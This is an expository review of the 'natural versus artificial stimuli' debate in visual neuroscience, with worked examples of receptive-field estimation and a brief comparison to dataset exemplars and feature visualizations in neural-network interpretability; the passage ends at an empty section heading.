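# Natural versus artificial stimuli in sensory neuroscience, and dataset exemplars versus optimized visualizations in interpretability

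## Kinds of stimuli and how neurons and network units are characterized

Sensory neuroscience is the study of how nerve cells respond to light, sound, touch and other signals from the outside world. Experimenters present a stimulus to an animal and record the activity that follows. The stimulus may be natural, such as a film of a forest, or artificial, such as a pattern of stripes or a field of flickering dots. Vision scientists have argued for decades over which serves better, most famously in a pair of opposed essays from 2005. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, counts the question among the most persistently debated in experimental design. Researchers face a similar choice in interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks. To learn what one part of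 a network responds to, they can search real data for the items that activate it most, or have a computer build an input that activates it as strongly as possible.

### Receptive fields, tuning and encoding models

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Characterizing a sensory neuron means finding the rule that relates what the animal sees or hears to how fast the neuron fires. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write this rule as $r = f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of numbers describing the stimulus, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and $r$ is the expected firing rate.

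The classic way to estimate $f$ is to record from one cell at a time. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, lowered fine tungsten electrodes into the brains of anaesthetized cats and projected patterns of white light onto a screen 1.5 metres away. They recorded from most cells for an hour or two and from a few for as long as nine hours. Newer methods can record from many more cells. Li (2025), in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, used a microscope that detects the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein in active cells, and obtained reliable responses from 3,414 neurons in sixteen mice.

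No method comes close to testing every stimulus. Li calculates that even a toy screen of 10 by 10 pixels, each with ten possible shades of grey, can show $10^{100}$ different images, far more than there are atoms in the universe. An experimenter therefore shows a tiny sample, called the stimulus ensemble, and needs some assumption about $f$ to infer the unmeasured responses from the measured ones.

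The oldest summary of a visual neuron is its receptive field, which Hubel and Wiesel define as the region of the retina or visual field where stimulation can influence the cell's firing. In the cat's retina these regions are concentric. Light in the center makes the cell fire and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the other way round. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, Hubel and Wiesel found that many cells instead had excitatory and inhibitory areas side by side with straight borders between them, which gives the field an orientation. When Li tried to map receptive fields with small flashes in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the retina, only about 67% of the neurons had a clearly defined one.

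Tuning describes how a neuron's response changes while the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus and holds the others fixed. Orientation is the standard example. For cells whose receptive field had a long, narrow centre, Hubel and Wiesel found that turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from its best angle usually reduced the response sharply or abolished it. A tuning curve is one slice through $f$, so even a very precise orientation tuning curve doesn't show how orientation interacts with other properties, such as colour or motion.

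An encoding model predicts a response to any stimulus. The researcher fits the model's parameters to one part of a recording and checks its predictions against another part. This takes a lot of data. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* describes a typical recording from a single neuron as about 300 film segments of roughly 100 frames each, or about 30,000 pairs of stimulus and response.

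The standard encoding model for early vision is the linear-nonlinear model, which has two steps. The linear step multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The set of weights is the filter, and people often use "receptive field" to mean this filter as well as the region it covers. The nonlinear step passes the sum through a fixed function $g$, which most simply turns negative sums into zero, because a neuron cannot fire fewer than no spikes:

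$$r = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

An imaginary cell receives light from three vertical strips, with weights −1, +2 and −1. A slit of light on the middle strip gives a sum of 2, and the cell fires. A slit on either side strip gives −1, which $g$ maps to a firing rate of zero. Light on all three strips gives 0, so the cell does not respond to a bright blank screen. Hubel and Wiesel found that diffuse light hardly affected real cells of this type.

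The model is attractive because it needs few measurements. Victor points out that if responses to separate stimuli add up, it is enough to probe each dimension of the stimulus once, or a few times if one allows for a function like $g$. For Li's toy screen, that means a few hundred measurements instead of $10^{100}$. Victor adds that a system that is linear for one complete set of basic patterns is linear for every other, so for a perfectly linear neuron the choice between spots, stripes and photographs would be a matter of convenience. The choice matters scientifically because real neurons depart from the model. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues report in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision* that models of this kind tend to predict responses to new stimuli poorly, especially natural ones.

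Hubel and Wiesel had already encountered this departure in V1. They sorted 303 cortical cells into two groups and called 233 of them simple. A simple cell has distinct excitatory and inhibitory areas. The effects of light add up within each area, and the two kinds of area cancel each other. One can map these areas with small spots and use the map to predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes. This is close to a verbal description of the linear-nonlinear model.

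The other 70 cells, which they called complex, did not follow these rules. One of them did not respond to round spots of any size. By trial and error they found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field. The response fell off quickly as the slit widened, although a wider slit should have worked better if light had added up as it does in a simple cell. Another complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere within about 16 degrees of the visual field.

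Pooling several filters can produce such a cell. Suppose the imaginary cell has four strips and two filters, with weights −1, +2, −1, 0 and 0, −1, +2, −1, and applies $g$ to each filter's sum before adding the results. A slit on either the second or the third strip now gives 2, so position matters less. Light on both strips gives 1 from each filter, which also adds up to 2. No single filter followed by a rising function can do this, because two strips that each excite the cell on their own would excite it more together.

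Later researchers replaced Hubel and Wiesel's judgement by eye with a ratio. They drift a grating, a pattern of alternating light and dark bands, across the field and divide the part of the response that rises and falls with the passing bands (F1) by the average response (F0). A simple cell's response follows the bands, so its ratio is above 1, while a complex cell fires steadily wherever the bands are, so its ratio is below 1. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* uses this test to sort 37 cells from a neighbouring area of cat cortex into 20 simple and 17 complex. The 1962 proportions are somewhat uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of their 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, were less confident about the layout of those cells' fields, and allowed that some might have been complex.

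### Four kinds of stimulus

A natural stimulus is a photograph, film or sound taken from the world. Li showed mice four films, including one of a running cat and one of a baby owl. For an artificial network, the equivalent is an item from the data it ordinarily processes.

Experimenters build parametric stimuli from a few controlled variables. In a grating, the usual example, they can change the orientation, spacing, contrast or position of the bands without changing the others. The weakness is that they must first choose the right family of patterns. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that cells in the cat's visual cortex did not fire when Hubel and Wiesel showed them the circular spots that worked in the retina. In 1958, after several hours with one cell, they were sliding a black dot into their instrument when the cell suddenly began to fire rapidly.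 After that, they used slits, bars and edges as their working stimuli.

White noise is a random stimulus whose values at different pixels or times are statistically independent. In a simple version, a computer makes each square of a grid black or white with equal probability on every frame. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, white noise came into use after a first wave of studies with points, bars and gratings, and it allows a complete description of a neuron if the neuron is linear. The researcher only has to average the frames that came just before each spike. Because the pixels are independent, any structure in the average reflects the cell's filter rather than regularities in the stimulus.

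An optimized stimulus comes from a search that tries to maximize the response of one neuron or unit. DiMattina and Zhang describe such experiments in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area whose neurons respond to complicated shapes. A program generated many three-dimensional shapes, and the experimenters recorded a neuron's response to each. The shapes that made the neuron fire most were most likely to survive into the next round, where the program recombined and altered them. After several rounds, the surviving shapes drove the neuron well, although the program could generate an enormous number of shapes and most had no effect on it.

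Artificial stimuli include parametric stimuli, white noise and optimized stimuli, which differ in two ways that affect what an experiment can show. First, the experimenter designs a grating, chance produces white noise, and the neuron's responses guide the search for an optimized stimulus. Second, the experimenter doesn't always know the statistics of the stimulus ensemble, such as how often each brightness occurs and how the value of one pixel depends on the value of another. She knows them exactly for gratings and white noise because she specified them, but not for optimized stimuli, whose statistics depend on the neuron, the search procedure and the space searched.

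Natural stimuli fall somewhere between these two conditions. Their power is roughly proportional to $1/f^2$, where $f$ is now spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles in a given stretch of the image. But Victor notes that random images with only this property look nothing like photographs, so natural scenes have much more structure than the formula captures. Natural stimuli that move at the same speed can also differ in content, as when one stretch of film shows bark and another shows water. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that such differences are much larger among natural stimuli than among the drifting patterns and moving dots usually used in their place.

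Some stimuli fall between natural and artificial. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* uses synthetic textures, which a computer generates to match many statistics of natural textures. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a mouse watched clips from real films mixed with computer-generated movement through a virtual environment.

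### Units of artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the weights in those calculations until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. A unit is a part of the network small enough to study by itself. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one filter that the network applies at every position in an image), or a learned feature (a combination of many neurons' activity that researchers extract with a separate fitting procedure). A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input, analogous to a biological neuron's firing rate.

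A typical artificial neuron closely resembles the linear-nonlinear model, since it computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Turner and colleagues describe deep networks as a hierarchical extension of linear-nonlinear models. Unlike physiologists, researchers studying networks can read every weight, record every activation without noise and present as many inputs as they like. But the weights of a unit several layers deep apply to the outputs of earlier units rather than to pixels, so reading them does not show what sort of picture activates the unit. To find that out, researchers present inputs and record the responses, as physiologists do.

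Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this practice back to Hubel and Wiesel's search for the stimuli that make a cell fire. They describe two ways to apply it to a network unit. The first is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most strongly, commonly the top nine, which are called dataset exemplars. The second is to make an optimized stimulus, called a feature visualization, by starting from a random image and changing its pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation, usually under constraints that keep the result recognizable. For a unit in a language model, the exemplars are passages of text.

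Dataset exemplars correspond only loosely to natural stimuli, and feature visualizations only loosely to artificial ones. A physiologist who shows a film does not usually pick its frames because they excite the neuron, whereas a dataset exemplar is by definition an item that excites the unit. The artificial stimuli in most of the older debate were gratings and noise, which, unlike feature visualizations, were not tuned to the particular cell being studied. This leaves open which kinds of stimulus reveal what a neuron or a unit does, and whether the choice between exemplars and feature visualizations is the same as the choice between films and gratings.

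## The 2005 exchange over natural and artificial stimuli in vision science

In 2005 vision scientists published four assessments of how well they understood V1 and whether their choice of stimuli was limiting that understanding. Olshausen and Field concluded in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* that most of its function remained unexplained. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, published in November, was a joint review by Carandini, Demb and six colleagues, including advocates of both natural and artificial stimuli. In the December issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Felsen and Dan called natural stimuli vital in *A natural approach to studying vision*, while Rust and Movshon argued in *In praise of artifice* that experimenters should use natural stimuli only to test models built with synthetic ones.

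### Olshausen and Field's five problems

Olshausen restates the argument in his section of the joint review. He accepts that the field has a standard model of V1 neurons, which adds normalization to the linear-nonlinear model. Normalization divides a cell's response by the combined activity of neighbouring cells. But no one knew how well this model described the whole population of V1 neurons during natural vision, and he gives five reasons for doubt.

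The first problem is biased sampling. A physiologist moves an electrode through the cortex until she finds a cell that fires, so she tends to find active ones. Estimates of the brain's energy use imply that the average neuron in primate cortex fires only about once a second, yet many studies report background rates well above that. In his slides for *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a 2004 version of the argument, Olshausen estimates that experimenters miss 5–10% of neurons because their spikes are small, 5–10% because they seem unresponsive, and 50–60% because they fire too rarely. Allowing for overlap, he estimates that physiologists had adequately sampled 40% of the population.

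The largest of these numbers depends on an assumption about firing rates. Olshausen plots an exponential distribution with an average of either one or four spikes per second. If the average is one, the share of cells firing below a rate $c$ is $1 - e^{-c}$, so an experimenter who overlooks cells firing below 0.8 spikes per second misses 55% of all cells. If the average is four, the same experimenter misses only 18%.

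Olshausen's second complaint is that experimenters rely on spots, gratings and white noise, which suit the analysis of linear systems, and on other stimuli designed around existing ideas of what neurons should respond to. In a nonlinear system, responses to these stimuli don't guarantee correct predictions for combinations of them. Experimenters therefore have to assume something about where the important nonlinearities lie, and Olshausen and Field assume that stimuli from the animal's own environment are most likely to bring them out. Physiologists had avoided natural scenes because they seemed variable and uncontrolled. Olshausen answers that researchers were learning to model the structure of natural images and should soon be able to generate stimuli from those models, with adjustable parameters.

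He also thinks that theories of V1 are biased, because journals and colleagues reward a tidy story over a report that a theory fits badly. The division into simple and complex cells may partly reflect how experimenters tested them. No one in computer vision had managed to find even the outline of an object with filters of this kind, though many researchers think these cells detect edges. Olshausen suspects that V1 helps infer three-dimensional surfaces from flat images, which would require signals from higher areas as well as filters.

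The remaining two problems are context and failed prediction. Some 60–80% of the variation in the response of a neuron in layer 4, the main input layer of V1, depends on other V1 neurons or on inputs from outside the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Experiments with bars and gratings can show that surrounding stimuli matter, but there are too many possible surroundings to test them all, and Olshausen wants to know what happens in natural ones. When researchers showed V1 neurons natural films, their models explained only 30–40% of the variance in the responses. The models often predicted too small a response and sometimes missed a burst of firing. In the LGN, by contrast, a linear model predicted nearly every event, and its errors were mostly in the size of the response.

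Olshausen estimates that about 85% of V1's function remains unexplained. If physiologists have sampled 0.4 of the neurons, and models explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in their responses, then multiplying the two gives 0.12 to 0.16 of V1's function accounted for.

The multiplication behind the 85% figure counts every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained. If the standard model worked as well for those neurons as for the familiar ones, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. Much of the 85% therefore comes from how physiologists find cells, a problem that natural films alone would not fix. Later evidence supports the worry about sampling. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* describes an Allen Institute survey of 60,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, of which fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About two-thirds of the others responded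 reliably but in more specialized ways, and the remaining third did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment. The share of cells that fit a model isn't an estimate of variance explained, though, and most of the older work was on cats and monkeys.

### Efficient coding and the case for natural stimuli

Felsen and Dan start from the field's aim of understanding how neural circuits process the stimuli that animals meet in nature. They argue that this requires knowing both the characteristics of natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them. Most existing ideas came from simple parametric stimuli, and a growing number of researchers doubted that these were sufficient on their own. This argument still allows wide use of gratings. It conflicts with Rust and Movshon's position only when researchers use natural stimuli to find out what a neuron computes.

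The usual explanation for why neurons should behave differently when the stimulus is natural is efficient coding, the idea that the senses are adapted to the statistics of their surroundings. In Horace Barlow's 1961 version, the early visual system reduces redundancy. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so signalling every point separately would be mostly repetitive. For example, a row of five pixels with brightness 50, 50, 50, 90 and 90 can be rebuilt from the first value and the differences between neighbours (0, 0, 40, 0), and only the nonzero difference needs a signal.

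Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied a related idea to photographs. They had a program describe each small patch of image $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ in amounts $a_i$, and choose the patterns and amounts that made the following quantity as small as possible:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

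The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many patterns at once, so the program searches for patterns that can describe any given patch with only a few of them (a sparse code). The resulting patterns were small, oriented and selective for a particular scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells, although the program used no recordings from neurons.

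This result suggests that simple cells are well suited to natural images. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) add that natural images contain many important kinds of structure beyond linear relations between pairs of pixels. White noise has none of this structure, so if some V1 neurons have mechanisms adapted to it, experiments that use only noise may never reveal them.

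Rust and Movshon reply that no one knows what the brain is optimizing. Some researchers look for a sparse code and others for patterns whose activity is statistically independent, and the details of the resulting model cells depend on that choice. The results can therefore give only a qualitative impression of the real mechanisms. The model cells also tend to resemble simple cells as physiologists described them decades ago, and rarely include more than one or two of the mechanisms found since.

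These are good objections to deriving neurons' properties from photographs, but they don't count against the weaker claim that neurons are adapted to natural scenes. Rust and Movshon accept in their opening sentence that the visual system evolved to process natural images. They deny that this settles how to run an experiment. Even if a neuron evolved to process natural scenes, a grating may make it easier to find out how the neuron works.

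### Rust and Movshon's defence of synthetic stimuli

Rust and Movshon attribute the enthusiasm for natural stimuli to two mistaken beliefs. One is that 40 years of work had failed to capture important aspects of V1 neurons. The other is that simplistic stimuli were a major cause of the failure.

They answer by describing how models of V1 had developed. What they call the old standard model, from around 1985, treats a simple cell as a linear-nonlinear model with a single filter. A complex cell has two filters with the same bands, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and the model squares their outputs and adds them. When a grating with its bands at position $\theta$ appears, the two filters give $A\cos\theta$ and $A\sin\theta$. Because

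$$(A\cos\theta)^2 + (A\sin\theta)^2 = A^2$$

the response is the same wherever the bands fall, which is how a complex cell behaves. Rust and Movshon say that these models also gave a credible account of responses to checkerboards, random textures and photographs of natural scenes.

The old models had five gaps, all of which experimenters had since found ways to describe:

- Many cells have more filters than the one or two in the old model, and combine them in less simple ways.
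- Gain controls turn a cell's sensitivity up or down according to the average brightness, the contrast and the timing of the stimulus.
- Cells adapt, so their responses depend on the contrast they have recently seen.
- Stimuli outside the classical receptive field can suppress the response (surround suppression).
- Spikes over short intervals, below about 50 milliseconds, follow more regular patterns than the random process in the old model.

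Rust and Movshon combine these additions into a new standard model. They say that experimenters discovered all of them with synthetic stimuli, such as bars and gratings, rather than natural ones. They also know of no demonstration that the model fails to capture a V1 response to a natural stimulus.

Both points are weaker than they first look. Physiologists had used synthetic stimuli almost exclusively for most of those 40 years, so most of their discoveries would have come from synthetic stimuli in any case. The record shows that bars and gratings can reveal these mechanisms, but not how many others they missed. The new model had not yet failed on natural scenes, partly because no one had been able to test it on them. Rust and Movshon acknowledge that no one could yet fit all of its parts to a single cell.

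They first argue that natural stimuli give the experimenter too little control. The statistics of natural images are complex and poorly understood, and an experimenter who doesn't know what is in a stimulus can't design a controlled test with it. She could use a complete model of a neuron to find out which of those statistics matter to it, but the experiment is supposed to produce that model. Olshausen's hope for adjustable models of natural images is a partial answer. Such models would restore her control, but she would be using synthetic images instead of photographs.

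Correlations in natural images create a further difficulty. If a cell responds only to the left edge of a tree trunk, the average of the photographs shown just before its spikes will also contain a right edge, because left edges usually have right edges nearby. The right edge will then look like part of what the cell responds to. White noise avoids this problem because its pixels are independent. Correcting for correlations is straightforward in a simple system, but when the system's structure is unknown, the correction requires assumptions about the computation under study.

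Researchers who used natural images knew about this problem. In the joint review, Dan explains that natural images have little power at fine scales, so correcting for their correlations amplifies noise there. Her group corrected only up to a chosen limit, which affected their estimate of how the cell responds to fine detail. Still, the receptive fields they measured in cat complex cells with natural images were similar to those they measured with random stimuli, so correlations don't always spoil the result. Rust and Movshon acknowledge that the size of the problem is hard to determine and worth exploring empirically.

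Rust and Movshon's most effective argument concerns how to interpret a model's poor predictions. They point out that spike-triggered analysis, which includes averaging the frames before each spike, fits a particular model, although it can seem to assume none. The model is usually a variant of the old standard one, with filters, an instantaneous nonlinear function and random spiking. It leaves out gain control, adaptation and surround suppression, all of which natural scenes almost certainly engage. When such a model explains only a small part of the response to a natural film, the most likely reason may be that it lacks mechanisms already known from work with gratings. Until someone can fit a model that includes these mechanisms, no one can tell whether a failure on natural scenes comes from known mechanisms or new ones.

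This objection undercuts the 0.3 to 0.4 in Olshausen's calculation, because that figure measures how far an incomplete model falls short. Olshausen expected it. He agrees that suppression, adaptation and a realistic account of spiking might improve the fit, but doubts that they would be enough, because the models miss whole events in V1. Adjusting the gain can scale a predicted response, but it can't produce one where the filter gives nothing. He suspects that interactions among many neurons are responsible, and that models will need to include the activity of a cell's neighbours. His doubt is reasonable, but it is a guess about models no one had built. An extra filter, which is on Rust and Movshon's list, could also account for a burst that the first filter missed.

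Rust and Movshon conclude that natural stimuli should be used to test models, not to build them. They imagine a model that includes all the known mechanisms but still fails on natural scenes. They argue that natural stimuli would then not help the experimenter find what is missing. She would have to return to artificial stimuli to test specific hypotheses, though she could design those stimuli with the structure of natural images in mind.

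Jack Gallant, whose group had recorded many of the responses to natural films, describes a way round this in the joint review. Researchers fit models with different mechanisms to a recording made with natural films, then compare their predictions on the 5–10% of the data held back from fitting. They can then identify the causes of poor predictions, including missing mechanisms, and estimate how much each one matters. They can also fit flexible models, such as artificial neural networks, that assume little about the neuron. Gallant admits that a flexible model may spread its description of the neuron over so many parameters that no one can interpret it directly.

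Rust and Movshon concede that in higher cortical areas, where neurons have complex properties and no one knows the circuitry, natural stimuli "may be the best or even the only way to begin". They see discovery as a search for stimuli that work, followed by a phase of hypothesis and test, and they think V1 research had already reached the second phase. Much of the disagreement over V1 is therefore about how far that research had come, since someone who believes that 85% of V1 function is still unexplained will want to keep exploring.

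### The shared standard, and what remained in dispute

Carandini and seven colleagues agreed that researchers can claim to know what the visual system does when they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. They also agreed that few existing models had been tested this way, and that a workable model should contain at least one linear receptive field.

By that standard, the early visual system was only partly understood, and understanding declined at later stages of the pathway. Standard models predicted about 80% of the variance in retinal responses, though mostly to white noise. In V1, they explained about 35–40% of the explainable variance in responses to natural scenes. Explainable variance excludes random variation between repeated showings of the same stimulus, which no model could predict. In V4, a later area, a similar model explained about 10%.

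These numbers are hard to compare because researchers tested models on different stimuli, such as flashed photographs or films, over different timescales, and with different measures of success. For one simple cell in the review, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.73, the highest in its study, which means the model explained only about 53% of the variance. Gallant's group first reported that a model explained about 20% of the total variance in V1, and later that a related model explained about 40% of the explainable variance.

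Several parts of the dispute were therefore empirical questions that better recordings could settle, including how many neurons electrodes miss, whether a neuron's receptive field changes when the stimulus becomes natural, and above all how well a model with all the known mechanisms would predict responses to films. Carandini and colleagues say that no one seems to have built such a model of V1 and tried it on complex films, and that until someone does, the field remains open to Olshausen's criticisms.

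The rest concerned how to use limited recording time, and the review gives reasons for both strategies. Some of its contributors think that models of neurons are so nonlinear that fitting them directly to complicated stimuli is hopeless. They cite Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked out the mechanism of the spike with a highly artificial stimulus, holding a nerve cell's voltage at fixed values. Valerio Mante and colleagues had followed the same approach in the LGN, using gratings to set almost all of a model's parameters and then testing it on a Disney cartoon and on film from a camera on a cat's head. The model predicted the responses better than a fixed linear receptive field did, with the same two parameters left free for each.

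Other contributors reply that neurons in the visual cortex, particularly beyond V1, probably analyse scenes in ways that go well beyond detecting edges, and that starting with gratings there could be hopeless too. The LGN success doesn't refute them, because physiologists already had a good idea of which mechanisms an LGN model needed. Without such an idea, they have no model whose parameters they could set with gratings. No single experiment could decide between these strategies for all areas, because artificial stimuli are efficient when the experimenter has specific hypotheses to distinguish, while natural ones are more useful when she doesn't yet know what to vary.

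### The 2016 symposium

Peter Scarfe of the University of Reading reopened the question at the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. He noted that the vast majority of experiments still used very artificial stimuli and tasks, although computers could by then generate adjustable images that observers couldn't tell from photographs. Recording from neurons with natural scenes also remained hard. Even in the retina, taking their full complexity into account "seems daunting", according to *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022).

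Movshon's position had hardly changed. He said that lines, gratings, random dots and textures with controlled statistics had given a clear picture of many visual mechanisms, and asked what more a reasonable person could want. Most of the other speakers worked between the two extremes. David Brainard, for example, uses physically accurate computer graphics to study how people see the colour of objects. He can change the lighting or the object while keeping the scene realistic, which is difficult with real objects. He can also add the complexities of natural viewing one at a time to see which matter.

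Roland Fleming, who studies how people see materials, gave a reason for using realistic stimuli that had played little part in 2005. To find out why silk looks soft or honey looks runny, a researcher needs stimuli that look like silk or honey, and so far only real or photorealistic ones do. He still expected this work to lead to simpler stimuli. Jenny Read had a similar constraint with praying mantises, which judge depth with two eyes and strike at prey. Her stimuli had to be natural enough to make an untrained insect strike, but for some questions she needed images that never occur in nature, such as pairs in which one eye's image has the reverse contrast of the other's.

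Johannes Burge came closest to disputing Movshon's claim directly. He said that the field was full of models that account very well for performance with artificial stimuli but generalize poorly to natural ones. His method was to work out the best possible way to do a task with natural stimuli, such as estimating speed or depth, and compare human performance with that ideal. The rules he derived from natural stimuli also predicted how people perform with the classic artificial ones. This evidence comes from human judgements in three depth-related tasks and doesn't show how any particular neuron works, but it does go against the expectation that models built on natural stimuli will be too complicated to interpret or to generalize.

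## What a set of stimuli can and cannot reveal in principle

Rust and Movshon warned that correlations in photographs can make a cell that responds to left edges appear to respond to right edges too. Calculations with hypothetical cells show that whether an experimenter can correct this error depends on how the cell combines its inputs and which combinations of features the stimulus set contains.

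### Correcting for correlations

The classic analysis computes the spike-triggered average, which is the mean of the stimuli that came just before spikes minus the mean of all the stimuli. Suppose an image has two features, such as the brightness of two neighbouring points, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. A linear cell's firing rate is a constant plus the value of the first feature, so its true filter is (1, 0).

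To get the spike-triggered average, up to an overall scale, the researcher multiplies each feature by the cell's response and averages over all the images. For the first feature this gives its variance, 1. For the second it gives the correlation with the first, 0.8. The average is therefore (1, 0.8), and the cell seems to use both features. In general, the average is the true filter multiplied by the covariance matrix $C$, a table of how each feature varies with itself and with the others:

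$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Because the researcher knows her own stimuli, she knows $C$, and multiplying by its inverse restores the filter:

$$\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

White noise doesn't need this step. Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, described a general version of the step for filters that extend over space and time, so that physiologists could use animal calls or natural scenes as stimuli.

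Dan's group limited this correction because it amplifies noise. Theunissen and colleagues show that the correction amounts to dividing by the stimulus variance along each of a set of independent directions in the stimulus space. In the example, these directions are the sum and difference of the two features, which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 when scaled to unit length. Dividing by 0.2 makes any error in the difference five times larger.

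The problem gets much worse as the correlation rises. If it is 0.99, the spike-triggered average should be (1, 0.99). If the researcher instead measures (1, 0.89) from a limited number of spikes, the correction gives roughly (6, −5), so a cell that ignores the second feature appears to respond strongly to both, in opposite directions. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) reports that the largest and smallest variances in natural stimuli can differ by several orders of magnitude. The directions in which the stimulus barely changed can then dominate the estimate.

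A common remedy is to leave out the directions with the smallest variance. If the researcher drops the difference in the example and keeps only the sum, her estimate becomes (0.5, 0.5). This estimate is stable, but it wrongly attributes half of the response to a feature the cell does not use. Other methods shrink the poorly measured parts of the filter instead of removing them. In *Methods for first-order kernel estimation*, Willmore and Smyth compared several corrections on simulated, nearly linear simple cells and found that a regularized method of this kind needed the fewest stimuli. Sometimes no correction is good enough. *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* reports filters only for white noise and weakly correlated noise, because natural films were too strongly correlated to give robust, unbiased estimates from limited data.

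### Nonlinear cells and non-Gaussian stimuli

With enough data, the correction recovers the filter of a linear cell from any ensemble in which the features vary at least partly independently. Real neurons have thresholds, and Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, derive what happens to a cell that has a single filter followed by a nonlinear function $g$. If the stimuli are Gaussian, meaning that every feature and every weighted sum of features follows a bell curve, then

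$$\langle x_i\, r\rangle = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\Big\langle \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the ensemble. Because $r = g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)$, the slope of the response along feature $j$ is always $w_j$ times the slope of $g$. The nonlinear function therefore changes only the length of the spike-triggered average. Its direction is still $C\mathbf{w}$, and the same correction works.

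The correction fails when the cell is nonlinear and the stimuli are non-Gaussian, as natural ones are. Three imaginary photographs, shown equally often and described by two features, demonstrate this. The first feature is the step in brightness, which is 1 from dark to light, −1 from light to dark and 0 when there is no step. The second is the contrast of the surrounding region, which is high (1) in the two photographs with a step and low (−2) in the one without. Both cells below respond only to the step.

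| Photograph | Step | Contrast | Spikes, linear cell | Spikes, threshold cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light to dark | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No step | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark to light | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two features are uncorrelated, because their products (−1, 0 and 1) add up to zero. For the linear cell, the spike-weighted total for contrast is 0×1 + 1×(−2) + 2×1 = 0, so the analysis correctly gives contrast no weight. The threshold cell fires only for the third photograph, so its spike-triggered average is (1, 1). Dividing by the variances of the two features, 2/3 and 2, gives (1.5, 0.5), so contrast still gets a third as much weight as the step. More data would not help, because this calculation contains no noise.

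Sharpee and colleagues measured how large the error can be by simulating a simple cell with a threshold and showing it 30-by-30-pixel patches of real photographs. They calculated the average exactly, as if they had unlimited data, to remove sampling noise. After the covariance correction, the overlap between the estimated and true filters was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance, the correction recovered the filter. The error therefore came from structure in photographs beyond correlations between pairs of pixels. It grew with the strength of the nonlinearity and nearly disappeared when the model cell was so noisy that its threshold had little effect.

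The bias can arise without correlations, as the three photographs show. Lesica and colleagues also found it with uncorrelated values drawn from a distribution with many low values and a few very high ones. They compare the problem to counting spikes to find which eye drives a cell more strongly when one eye has received more flashes. The experimenter has to divide each eye's count by its number of flashes. Their correction similarly gives less weight to stimuli that occur more often than others of the same overall size. It worked on simulated cells, but it requires estimating how probable each stimulus is, which becomes harder as the number of pixels grows.

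Natural stimuli do not always cause this error. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) note that the size of any artifact depends on how the cell's nonlinearity interacts with the stimulus ensemble. They advise running a control experiment with Gaussian stimuli, since no general method removes such artifacts from the standard analysis.

They also describe a kind of cell for which the average fails even with Gaussian noise. The model of a complex cell squares the output of its filters, so it responds equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative. These cancel in the spike-triggered average, leaving it blank. The standard alternative, spike-triggered covariance, identifies directions in which the stimuli before spikes vary more or less than the whole ensemble does. It can find several filters at once, but it is guaranteed to work only for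 Gaussian stimuli, whereas the average needs only an ensemble in which any two stimuli of the same overall size are equally likely. The filters it finds need not be the ones the cell uses, because different sets of filters can produce identical responses.

### Estimating the filter together with the nonlinearity

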